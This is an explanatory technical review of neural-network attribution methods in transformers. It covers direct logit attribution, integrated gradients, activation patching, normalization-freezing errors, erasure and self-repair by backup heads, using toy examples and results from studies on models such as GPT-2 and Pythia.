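# Attribution methods that are exact for part of a neural network but misleading about the whole

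## What attribution scores measure and in what sense they can be exact

An attribution method assigns credit for a neural network's output to the things that produced it, giving each a number called its attribution score. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort these methods by whether they credit features of the input (such as pixels or words), examples in the training data, or internal components of the network. All three kinds use nearly the same techniques. A researcher alters something and measures how the output changes, takes a derivative, or fits a linear model to the network's behaviour. Component attribution belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithm a trained network runs. Researchers use its scores to help decide which parts of a model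 to study, edit or prune.

Many attribution scores are exact, but "exact" can mean several things. The scores may add up to the output, equal the true derivative at one point, come from a rule that preserves a total at every layer, or match the result of one experiment without error. Scores with any of these properties can still mislead a reader who takes them as an account of how the whole network arrived at its output.

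### Inside a transformer

Most work on component attribution now concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers often track a logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another.

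The model keeps a vector at each token position between input and output. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token, and every layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one, forms a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add together. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each entry of the result through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries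 between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons. One common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

A last matrix, the unembedding W, maps the final stream to logits. Leaving normalization aside for a moment, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole model as

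logits = (embedding + sum of head outputs + sum of MLP outputs) · W

and multiply out the bracket, so that each component gets a term of its own. Normalization complicates this. Before the unembedding, and before each attention or MLP block, the model rescales the vector, typically by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. That divisor depends on every component at once. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, deal with it by freezing the divisor at the value it had on the actual run, after which the logits are linear in the layer outputs.

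Only this last step is linear. Each term in the sum is a nonlinear function of everything earlier in the network. A head in layer 3 adds a term to the logits and also changes the input to every later layer.

### Direct effects, total effects and how to measure them

Causal inference has names for these two routes, and McGrath and colleagues apply them to transformers. Take one prompt, and change one component's output from z to z′. The total effect is the resulting change in the model's output when everything after the component recomputes:

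total effect = Y(do Z = z′) − Y(do Z = z)

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the value by hand. For the direct effect, the experimenter sets Z to z′ but holds every other component at the value it had on the original run. Only the straight path through the residual stream is left open. A component at an earlier token position therefore has no direct effect on the prediction at the last position, whatever its importance, because information crosses positions only through later attention heads. The part of the influence that travels through later components is the indirect effect.

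Ablation is the usual way to measure a total effect. The experimenter replaces a component's output with zero, with its average over a dataset, or with its value on some other input. The choice matters because zero has no special meaning for most activations, and an average can be a value the network never produces. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example in which the joint activations of two neurons lie around a circle, so their mean falls in the empty centre.

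Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a contrasting prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with prompts about landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites the output of one MLP layer with the saved version. The rest of the model computes as usual, and the experimenter measures how far the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" move. This is repeated for every layer of interest. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so components that handle those shared features do the same work in each run, and patching detects only the components that depend on which landmark is named. This makes patching precise, but it also means that a component doing the same indispensable job on both prompts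 gets a score near zero.

The direction of the patch also matters. Copying activations from the corrupted prompt into the clean run ("noising") tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying clean activations into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If a component C needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does nothing. If either A or B is enough for C, corrupting only one does nothing, but restoring either one brings the behaviour back. Patching in only one direction will therefore miss A and B in one of these two circuits, even if every measurement is correct.

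### Four kinds of exactness

The sum of terms above is an identity. It is the right tool for measuring how much each component contributed directly to the output on this run, and it is easy to check. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models (networks that grade another model's answers), computes one term per component and tests that the terms plus a constant match the model's own reward to floating-point precision. A mismatch reveals a bug, but passing the test shows only that the terms add up. The library's documentation describes this kind of attribution as purely observational. Summing correctly is a weak requirement, because adding 5 to one component's score and subtracting 5 from another's leaves the total unchanged. The terms get their meaning from how the model computes them, not from having the correct total.

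A derivative gives the exact rate at which a network's output would change under a vanishingly small change in one quantity. The gradient collects these derivatives for many quantities, and a single backward pass computes them all. However, the gradient may not predict the effect of a larger change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) as a counterexample. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and attributes none of the rise to x. Attribution patching carries the same risk because it estimates the result of a patch by multiplying a gradient by a finite change in activation.

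Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the counterexample, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so x receives a score of 1, which is the entire change in the output. In general, integrated gradients adds up the slopes along the whole path, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). This property is called completeness.

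Integrated gradients scores can be exact, but they depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each variable a score of ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. Both results are correct because each attributes the change in f from a different baseline.

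A complete set of scores may reveal nothing about what the model would do if someone changed a feature. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who sees only the scores and must decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near an input, such as whether the output rises or falls with a feature. They prove that if the method is complete and also linear (meaning that in a model without interactions each feature gets the score it would get alone), the user cannot in general do better than guessing. A score of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature, nor does a positive score imply that raising the feature raises the output. The proof requires a model class that contains many piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks do, and a baseline that lies partly outside the neighbourhood in question.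 This is a worst-case result, so the scores may still work well on a particular family of models. However, the paper also reports failures on average across eight standard datasets, and finds that querying the model many times can do better.

Exactness can also come from a conservation rule. Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it backwards through the network. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes the principle: each neuron redistributes all the relevance it receives from above to the neurons below. Each layer therefore conserves relevance too, and the scores at the input sum to the output. The paper interprets each score as the share that an input contributed. Conservation alone cannot support that reading, because a rule that ignored the weights and split each neuron's relevance evenly among its inputs would also conserve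 the total. The scores show how the output divides under the chosen rule. Sundararajan and colleagues object that such rules can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. This is a defect when assigning credit to inputs. Credit among components should depend on the wiring, but it is less clear why it should depend on the choice of rule.

An intervention is exact in a more ordinary sense. The experimenter sets one component to a chosen value, changes nothing else directly, lets the later components respond, and measures the change in the output. The result is the total effect of that replacement on that prompt, with no approximation and no convention for dividing credit. It doesn't measure the effect of any other intervention. A network with n components has 2ⁿ sets of components that someone could ablate, and ablating them one at a time covers n of these.

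*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) proves that when the output is an affine function of the parts (a weighted sum plus a constant), inserting a part, removing it, and multiplying its gradient by its value all give the same score, and the scores add up to the total without error. When the function is not affine, the three scores can differ, and the function's curvature limits how far their sums can be from the total.

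### A backup unit

A model with two components is enough to pull the four apart. Let the output be y = a + b, where

b = 2·ReLU(0.5 − a)

and let a = 1. Then b = 0 and y = 1. The unit b is a backup. It stays at zero as long as a is large and switches on when a falls below 0.5.

| Measurement at a = 1 | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| Term in the sum | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 0 |
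| Share under a conservation rule that splits y in proportion to its terms | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in y when the experimenter sets this component alone to zero | 0 | 0 |

Setting both components to zero lowers y by 1.

All of these numbers are correct. The output on this run does consist entirely of a. The gradient at a is 1, because b is flat in that neighbourhood and y moves one for one with a. If the experimenter sets a to zero, b rises to 2·ReLU(0.5) = 1 and y stays where it was: the direct effect of the removal is −1, the effect through b is +1, and the total is 0. Setting b to zero changes nothing because b was zero already. So b appears in no row of the table, although it is the only reason why y survives the loss of a. (The bare derivative of y with respect to b is 1, but the same would hold for any term in the sum, including a unit that never switches on.)

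Replacing a with 0.5 leaves b off, so y drops to 0.5, whereas replacing a with 0 leaves y at 1. The smaller change to a therefore has the larger effect on y. Integrated gradients from a baseline of a = 0 gives a a score of 0, because the slope is −1 on the first half of the path and +1 on the second. This score is complete, since y equals 1 at both ends of the path. Bilodeau and colleagues warn about such cases, where a quantity gets a score of zero although the output is fully sensitive to it.

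McGrath and colleagues use a similar toy model, in which a second term is zero while the first has its normal value and otherwise makes up the difference. They built it to explain self-repair, in which later layers compensate, as they had observed in a real language model. Philosophers call this pattern preemption. Mueller distinguishes it from simultaneous overdetermination, where two causes act at the same time and either would be enough, and noted in 2024 that researchers had documented only preemption in large language models so far. Mueller also expects single ablations to find the main cause and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup is imperfect, but here it is perfect, so single ablations miss both causes.

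The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, does give b a nonzero score. It averages the difference a component makes over all the orders in which the components could be added back. Here y is 0 when both a and b are set to zero and 1 when either or both are restored, so each gets ½. But computing these scores requires joint interventions, and the number of them doubles with each additional component. The ½ also doesn't describe the actual run, in which b contributed nothing.

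Combining such scores into a claim about the whole model can give the wrong answer. Adding them fails here because the two ablation effects sum to 0, while the joint effect is 1. Chaining them fails too. Removing a changes b by 1, and changing b by 1 with a held fixed changes y by 1, yet removing a does not change y. Mueller explains this with a hiker who survives by ducking when a boulder comes. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking saved the hiker's life, but it would be strange to say that the boulder saved the hiker's life. Mueller expects the same of neural networks. If one component affects a second and the second affects a third, the first usually need not affect the third, except where everything passes through a single bottleneck.

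A ranking only requires the order of the scores to be right. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns scores by using them to decide which components a mask keeps. Adding any constant to all the scores leaves the mask unchanged, so their sum has no meaning. But a ranking can have the same flaw as the measurement it is based on. Single ablation gives a, b and a dead unit scores of zero, which ties them for last place. An engineer who pruned everything with a score of zero would delete both a and b and lose the whole output.

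Anyone who adds, chains or ranks the scores from an attribution method therefore needs to find out which conclusions about the whole model still hold, and how large the error is when they do not.

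## Direct logit attribution: splitting the output into one term per component

Direct logit attribution is the simplest way to score the components of a transformer. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and its score is how much that vector, sent straight to the unembedding, raises the logit of one answer relative to another. A single forward pass gives a score for every component, and the scores add up to the model's actual logit difference.

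### Deriving the identity

As before, the final residual stream r at the last token position is a sum of component outputs, r = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where the embedding and any bias vectors count as components too. Let d be the unembedding vector of answer A minus that of answer B. Without normalization, the logit difference would be r · d, and component i would contribute cᵢ · d.

Many models, GPT-2 among them, apply LayerNorm before the unembedding. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned weight γ and adds a learned bias β. With the divisor frozen at σ(r), its value on this run, the split becomes

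logit(A) − logit(B) = Σᵢ (c̄ᵢ ⊙ γ) · d / σ(r) + β · d

where c̄ᵢ is cᵢ minus its mean and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses essentially this formula for the logit of a single token. An attention head's output is itself a weighted sum over earlier positions, so the split can go further. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, compute one number for every layer, head and source token, ignoring normalization.

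This derivation holds for any values of the weights. The scores for a transformer with random weights would add up exactly, even though the network has learned nothing. They would also still add up if we arbitrarily split one head's output into two pieces and counted each piece as a component. An exact sum is therefore useful for catching bugs, but it provides no evidence about the network's mechanism.

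### Credit goes to the component that writes last

Suppose a model answers a question about the Colosseum. An early MLP layer retrieves the city, a middle head carries the result to the last position, and a late MLP layer uses it to raise the logit of the token "Rome". If the early layers store the city in directions that the unembedding ignores, direct logit attribution assigns the whole score to the late layer. This is correct about the direct effect, but it misleads someone who wants to know where the model found the city. According to *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), the method's main weakness is that it misses effects that pass through later layers, and so explains early layers poorly.

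The *reward-lens* experiments illustrate how much attribution scores and activation patching effects can differ. In Skywork, a reward model with 32 layers, the final MLP layer had one of the ten largest attribution scores on at least 198 of 200 preference pairs in each of three categories. On one pair about helpfulness, the last three MLP layers had the largest attribution scores, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. When activation patching was applied to the same pair, the largest effects came from the first two MLP layers and the first attention layer, at 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09. Averaged over three pairs, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for a second reward model, ArmoRM.

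These figures come from one pair per category, and patching does not locate the source of the preference either. The patch replaces a layer's activations at every position with those from the other completion. For layer 0, that comes close to swapping the text itself, so a large effect is expected. The final layer has no later component to compensate for it, so its small patching effect can't be due to redundancy, the paper's explanation for late MLP layers. Perhaps the final layer writes a similar amount on both completions. That amount would be included in a score for one completion but would cancel out in a patch between the two.

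*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) found a similar mismatch among attention heads. The paper looked for heads that retrieve a fact from a long document when the answer shares no words with the relevant passage (the "needle"). It scored each head by its direct contribution to the correct answer from the needle, minus its contribution from an equal length of other text. Only two of the ten highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B were also in the top ten from activation patching, and only three in Gemma-3-12B.

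The high-scoring heads do matter as a group, however. Disabling the top 50 in Qwen3-8B lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers from 0.401 to 0.000, while disabling random heads had little effect. When heads were ranked by attention alone, with the same subtraction, disabling the top 50 lowered the overlap to 0.148. Gema and colleagues therefore describe the top heads as collectively causal and warn against treating each one as individually important.

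They also disabled the heads with the most negative scores, and performance stayed near the baseline. They say these heads contribute strongly to the correct answer's logit, but draw on irrelevant text. If so, a head can make a large direct contribution to the right answer on every run and still be unnecessary for the task. But a head that reads the needle and lowers the correct answer's logit could also get a strongly negative score, so the experiment does not show how much the disabled heads contributed to the correct answer.

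Some researchers prefer direct attribution because it ignores what happens upstream. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies prompts in which some of the worked examples are wrong, and looks for the heads that resolve the conflict. Patching clean activations into an earlier head that detects the conflict would remove the conflict, so that head could be mistaken for one that resolves it. Direct attribution avoids this error because it measures what each head contributes given the evidence it received. This is a good argument when the question is which heads write the answer.

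Direct scores can also help researchers choose where to intervene. Zeng and colleagues take prompts in which the system message and the user give conflicting instructions, and find the heads where the user's text contributes more to the first output token than the system message does. In those heads, they amplify the stored vectors of the system message and shrink those of the user's text. With these edits, Llama-3.1-70B obeyed the system message in 92.0% of one set of conflicts, up from 4.9%. The edits also change what later layers receive, so the improvement supports the choice of heads as a group but does not confirm their individual scores.

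### Erasure in a four-layer model

The scores are sometimes misleading even about which answer a component favours. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons and head outputs, and Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components free up space by erasing what earlier ones wrote. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found this erasure in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional stream.

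They tracked each component's output with a measure called the projection ratio,

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

which gives the amount of vector b present in vector a. If b is a head's output and a is the stream at some later point, a ratio of 1 means that the output is still fully there, and 0 means that it has gone. If a is instead the output of a later component, a negative ratio means that this component writes in the opposite direction.

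The ratio for head 2 in layer 0 was about 1 right after the head wrote its output, stayed there through layer 1, and fell close to 0 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote against this head's output, together removing a median of 90.7% of it (quartiles 70.0% and 112.8%).

The layer-2 heads could be writing in the opposite direction to the early head by coincidence, so Janiak and colleagues tested whether they were responding to its output. They subtracted the early head's output from the input that the layer-2 heads use to compute what they write, without changing those heads' attention patterns. After layer 2, 0.91 of the early head's output remained in the stream, compared with 0.12 on a normal run. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this connection. The ratio still fell in later layers, so other components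 probably also erase the early head's output.

Direct logit attribution scores the write and the erasure separately. Suppose the early head contributes +2 to the logit difference between "bottom" and "top", and the six erasing heads together contribute −1.8. The scores are correct and add up to a net contribution of only 0.2, but an analyst would read them as a conflict between one head that promotes "bottom" and six that suppress it. Any useful effect the early head has may come through layers 0 and 1, which can read its output before it is erased. Direct logit attribution does not include that effect in the head's score.

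The real scores followed this pattern. Janiak and colleagues computed them for the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 text samples, counting only the part of the erasing heads' output that depended on the early head. The early head's contributions and those of the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.702. The fitted line had a slope of −0.613, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution.

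To build adversarial examples, the researchers then picked four tokens, including "bottom" and "Church", whose unembedding vectors happen to line up with the early head's output. They wrote a prompt for each that the token naturally completes. One prompt was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", and the early head got a substantial score for "bottom". But its score hardly changed when they replaced the head's input with activations from 300 unrelated texts, so the head was evidently not using the sentence about the cupboard. The same swap greatly changed the scores of four other heads that had ranked high on these prompts.

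The claim that the score is an artefact of erasure depends on two findings: the head writes nearly the same thing whatever the text, and later heads remove most of it. This control alone is not enough, because a head that always pushed toward "bottom" with nothing to cancel it would also be unchanged by the swap, and its effect on the output would be real. The evidence covers one head in one small model. Two of the paper's recommendations follow from the mechanism: averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push cancels out, and running activation patching as well.

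### The frozen denominator

The identity holds σ fixed. Actually removing a component changes the length of the stream, and with it the scale of every other component's contribution. Write r and c for the centred stream and the centred output of one component, and absorb γ into d. The true direct effect of removing c from the final stream is then

direct effect = c · d / σ(r) + (r − c) · d · (1/σ(r) − 1/σ(r − c))

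The first term is the direct logit attribution score. The second is the error from freezing, which grows with the logit difference that the rest of the stream produces.

Suppose a two-dimensional stream is divided by its length, and the output is the first coordinate of the result. If component a writes (3, 0) and component b writes (0, 4), the stream is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the output is 3/5 = 0.6. Direct attribution gives a the full 0.6 and b zero, and these scores add up to the output only because the analyst holds the length fixed at 5. Removing b actually reduces the length to 3 and raises the output to 1, so b's true direct effect is −0.4, all of it through the length. Removing a reduces the output to 0, so a's true direct effect is 0.6. The true effects therefore add up to 0.2, not 0.6.

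Some real neurons work much like b. The last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium contains "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but affect all logits about equally, so their scores on a logit difference are close to zero. These neurons act by changing the normalization scale, which makes the whole distribution sharper or flatter.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the denominator by replacing σ with a fixed average in one normalization block at a time, fine-tuning the model in between. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On filtered text, the resulting models had a cross-entropy loss roughly 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best comparison model. Replacing the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages raised the original model's loss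 but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

One study measured the error from freezing by comparing the attribution score of every head in GPT-2 Small with its true direct effect on the correct token's logit, over 1,000 text sequences. It divided the average absolute error by the average absolute direct effect.

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error of direct logit attribution | 95% interval |
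|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92–66.10% |
| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | 57.85% | 38.52–74.52% |
| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed | 0.00% | 0.00–0.00% |

The zero follows from the algebra, since a fixed divisor makes the second term vanish. The 49% is the substantive finding, because it means the standard approximation was off by about half the size of the quantity it approximates. That figure may not apply to logit differences. The error grows with what the rest of the stream contributes to a logit, which can include an offset shared by all tokens. Subtracting one logit from another removes that offset, so it could reduce the error.

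Removing LayerNorm makes the direct effect exact but does not account for indirect effects. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the total effect of a patch, on 480 prompts that the model had to complete with the correct one of two names. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused much of the method's error, but removing it did not improve the estimates (the average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082). The remaining nonlinearities, in the attention patterns and MLP layers, presumably cause the error.

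### Splitting a probability across layers

Users usually care about probabilities, and logit contributions do not translate into them additively, because the softmax is nonlinear. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, offers an exact split of a token's probability across layers. It builds on the logit lens, an older technique that applies the final normalization and unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model stopped there. Let f(h) be the probability of the target token that this readout gives for a stream vector h. Nguyen starts from a baseline vector (the average over the sequence), moves in straight lines through the streams at a chosen series of layers, and applies integrated gradients to each segment. By completeness, each segment's score is the difference between its endpoints:

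score of layer j = f(hⱼ) − f(hⱼ₋₁)

In the sum over layers, every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, leaving f(final) − f(baseline). Because f includes both normalization and softmax, the analyst doesn't have to freeze or linearize anything.

The scores are therefore the differences between successive logit-lens readings. Any list of vectors with the same first and last entries would give the same total, even if the entries between them were the model's own layers in shuffled order or vectors from a different prompt. As with the logit identity, a correct total doesn't show that the scores describe the computation well. Nguyen calls the telescoping step elementary and presents the split of probabilities as the paper's contribution.

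In the paper's example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers a question about the capital of Vietnam. The tokenizer splits the city's name into "H" and "anoi". For "anoi", the step into the final layer, 16, gets 0.59 of the probability, and the step into layer 12 gets 0.025. For the word "capital", the step into layer 12 gets 0.959. But layer 12 is the first layer scored, so its score includes everything the first twelve layers contributed. Scoring different layers would divide the probability differently.

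The small score at layer 12 for "anoi" means only that the final readout could not decode the answer from the stream at that point. An early layer may already have retrieved the city in a form that only later layers can use, in which case IG-Lens would attribute the answer to the later layers. Nguyen accepts this limitation in exchange for an exact sum and suggests direct logit attribution to readers who want a layer's total causal effect. That suggestion is mistaken, because direct logit attribution also leaves out a layer's effects through later layers.

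The paper proposes a good test, which is to find the layer by which most of a token's probability has become readable and check whether ablating that layer lowers the probability more than ablating other layers does. It does not report the result of this test, so for now the main evidence for the scores is that they add up exactly.

### When attribution predicts an intervention

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, write down the condition that additivity leaves out. They give a model prompts containing 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and measure how the logit difference y between two answer words changes when the number of Bs goes from 50 to 150. Call this change Δ. Each attention head i has a direct score sᵢ, and F is the change in the summed scores of a chosen set of heads between the two counts. The question is whether F predicts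 how much of Δ disappears when the experimenter sets the outputs of those heads to zero. For any prompt one can write

y after ablation = y − Σ sᵢ + ξ

where the sum runs over the ablated heads and ξ is whatever it takes to make the equation true. So far this is only a definition. The theorem assumes that the change in ξ between the two counts is at most ε in size, and concludes that the part of Δ removed by ablation differs from F by at most ε. The proof just subtracts the equation for low counts from the equation for high counts. A similar bound holds for activation patching.

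The result depends on the assumption that ε is small, which Li and colleagues say is "not a consequence of residual-stream additivity". The residual ξ contains everything that the direct score misses. For the backup unit in the previous section, removing a component with a score of 1 left the output unchanged, so ξ was 1, as large as the score. Later layers in real models can compensate in the same way. In the erasure example, ablating the early head would also remove the −1.8 that cancels it, so ξ would be about 1.8. In the two-dimensional example, removing b gives a ξ of 0.4. The scores add up exactly in all three examples.

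Under this bound, the error can be as large as a fraction ε/Δ of the behaviour, so small effects are hard to explain. In Pythia-410M, a small open language model, Δ was 0.239 when all the Bs came first and 3.184 when the order was random. An ε of 0.1 would be 42% of the first effect and 3% of the second.

Li and colleagues sampled 500 sets of heads for each of four symbol orders and correlated F with the effects of ablation and patching, but they did not measure ε. The correlations ranged from 0.841 to 0.923 for ablation and from 0.755 to 0.884 for patching. These high correlations do not bound the error, because the correlation would still be 1 if every ablation had exactly half the predicted effect. Such a scaling error is quite possible here, since their scores leave out the final normalization.

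However, direct attribution did well at choosing heads in this experiment. Sets chosen by attribution alone scored between 1.35 and 1.88 out of 2 on a combined test of removing and restoring the effect. Sets found by a search that intervened on whole sets of heads scored 1.41 to 1.88. Ranking heads by the effect of patching them one at a time gave 1.29 to 1.87, even though the ranking started from a shortlist chosen by attribution.

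This looks very different from the negative correlations in *reward-lens*, but the interventions were different too. Li and colleagues changed individual heads at the last position of the prompt, and most of the heads they selected were in the middle or late layers, a short way from the output. The reward-model experiment overwrote whole layers at every position, starting from the first layer. Much more computation follows such a change, and all of it can add to ξ. To find ε for a particular kind of intervention, an analyst has to run that intervention on at least a sample of components and compare the results with the scores.

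## Self-repair: later layers that compensate for a removed component

Even an exact ablation can misstate what a component was doing, because later layers may make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it for a single attention head as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect, with the normalization divisor frozen. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and its replacement adds nothing. If no later component reacted, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This is the residual ξ from the previous section, measured for one head. Self-repair can also be negative for a head with a positive direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call that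 downstream breakage, because it means that later components did worse without the head.

The definition covers only the direct effect. A head whose function is to pass information to later heads may have almost no direct effect to repair, and the formula gives little evidence about whether anything replaces that information.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reported the first known case, in GPT-2 Small. It studied indirect object identification (IOI), where the model is given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" appears twice and steer later heads away from it. Three "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers ablated the name movers, "backup name mover" heads, which do not normally copy the name, started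 doing so. The researchers also found "negative name movers", which lower the logit of the correct name when nothing is ablated, and speculated that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top choice, also compensated by lowering it less when an attention layer that promoted that choice was removed.

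They measured the compensation by adding up the changes in direct effect across all later layers. It was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation explained the most variance in the later layers' direct effects at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92%. But almost all of the response at that depth came from MLP layers that suppressed the answer less after the removal. The idea of one component taking over from another fits the earlier layers better.

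A total effect of zero therefore has two possible explanations. One is that a backup takes over when the first component is removed, as in the earlier toy model. The other, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, is that a later component always cancels the first component's output x, so their sum is zero whether or not the first component is removed. On the intact run, the backup's direct effect is 0 and the eraser's is −x.

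### How the repair works

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what the negative heads do. Their main example is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again because it is already in the text. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". An ablation that kept only this behaviour preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

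The correct answer in the IOI task is a name that has already appeared, so a negative head suppresses it once the name movers predict it. Ablating the name movers removes that prediction, which weakens the suppression and restores part of the lost logit. McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's share of the repair by dividing the rise in its contribution to the logit difference by the total rise across all later heads. Two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair.

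The backup heads, by contrast, raise the logit of a name they attend to, and they attend to it less while the name movers are predicting it. It is not clear what reduces their attention. Removing the answer token's unembedding direction from the signal they receive from the name movers made little difference to most of them, so those heads must be responding to something else in that signal.

On general text, Rushing and Nanda found individual MLP neurons that also repair by suppressing less. In Llama-7B, the strongest repairing neuron of the 11,008 in the final MLP layer made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. The neurons involved vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairing neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

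Some repair occurs even when no attention or MLP layer comes after the ablated head. This repair comes from the final normalization, because ablating the head changes the divisor. Direct logit attribution misses this effect because it treats the divisor as fixed.

Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the residual stream makes the stream shorter, so normalization scales up everything that remains. If it scales the remaining logits up by 2%, a gap of 10 between two tokens' logits grows to 10.2.

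Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization's contribution to self-repair is around 30% of the removed head's direct effect, though they once describe the figure as a share of the repair. They measured it on the 2% of tokens where the direct effect was largest, and clipped each token's share to between 0 and 100%. Because of the clipping, they say, the figure could also mean that normalization outweighs the head's whole direct effect about 30% of the time. They treat it as a sign that normalization matters, not as a precise measurement.

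More broadly, they found that repair on ordinary text is incomplete and very noisy. They ablated every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, and for many heads, the logit changed less on average than the head's direct effect would suggest. The amount of repair varied widely between tokens. On some tokens almost nothing compensated for the loss, while on others the compensation exceeded the direct effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct logit. For some heads in Pythia-410M, direct effect and ablation effect had no clear relationship. An analyst therefore cannot correct ablation scores by assuming that a fixed share of every effect, say 70%, is repaired.

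Rushing and Nanda argue that this is less of a problem for finding circuits. Some components matter far more than others, so an important head usually still stands out after losing a large fraction of its measured effect. This argument works when repair is partial, but it fails for heads whose loss the network compensates for almost completely, and the name movers are close to that case.

### Conditional Co-Ablation

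Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how close. In the intact GPT-2 Small, the correct name's logit exceeds the other name's by 2.57 on average. Setting the three name movers to zero lowers this margin by only 0.28. Yet their direct contributions add up to 2.52, so by Rushing and Nanda's definition, applied to the margin, self-repair is 2.24, or 89% of the direct effect. Adding the eight known backups to the ablation has a much larger effect:

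| Heads ablated | Sum of their single effects | Effect of ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

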